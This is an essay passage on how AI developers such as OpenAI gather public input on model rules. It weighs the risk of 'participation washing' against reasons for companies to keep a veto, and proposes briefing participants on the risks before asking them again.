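Critics fear that companies will use public input to make their own decisions look democratic. A company can interview 80,000 people, quote the most moving of them, and keep the rules it already preferred. It can also adopt the easiest suggestions and publicize those. Beltoft and colleagues call this participation washing, the term OpenAI used in 2023, and admit that it is hard to prevent through design. Huang and colleagues, aware of the same danger in their own work, wrote that they did not take lightly the responsibility of invoking "democratic legitimacy or public will", and avoided claiming that their participants represented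 the will of the American public.

Developers can reply that a binding vote would be irresponsible. A company has to obey the law, and it knows about risks that don't show up in a single exchange. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a looser rule could lead to mass manipulation and whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended. Participants had not weighed such trade-offs. For example, they judged erotica without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A thousand English readers also have no obvious right to set the rules for everyone else.

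These are good reasons for a company to keep a veto, especially over rules whose failure would hurt people who never took part, but weaker reasons to ignore the public's answers. OpenAI's participants didn't know about the risks because the company hadn't asked them to consider any. The Collective Dialogues team briefed its participants first and still finished each topic in about two weeks.

OpenAI could do something similar with the proposals it turned down. It could explain to the people who wanted tailored political content how a campaign might use it to send a different message to every voter, then ask them again. A chatbot interview would suit this well because the chatbot can explain the risk to each person, then ask which part of their answer changed and why. Some people would probably drop the idea. If most of them still wanted it, OpenAI could refuse anyway, but it could no longer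 say they hadn't thought about the risk.
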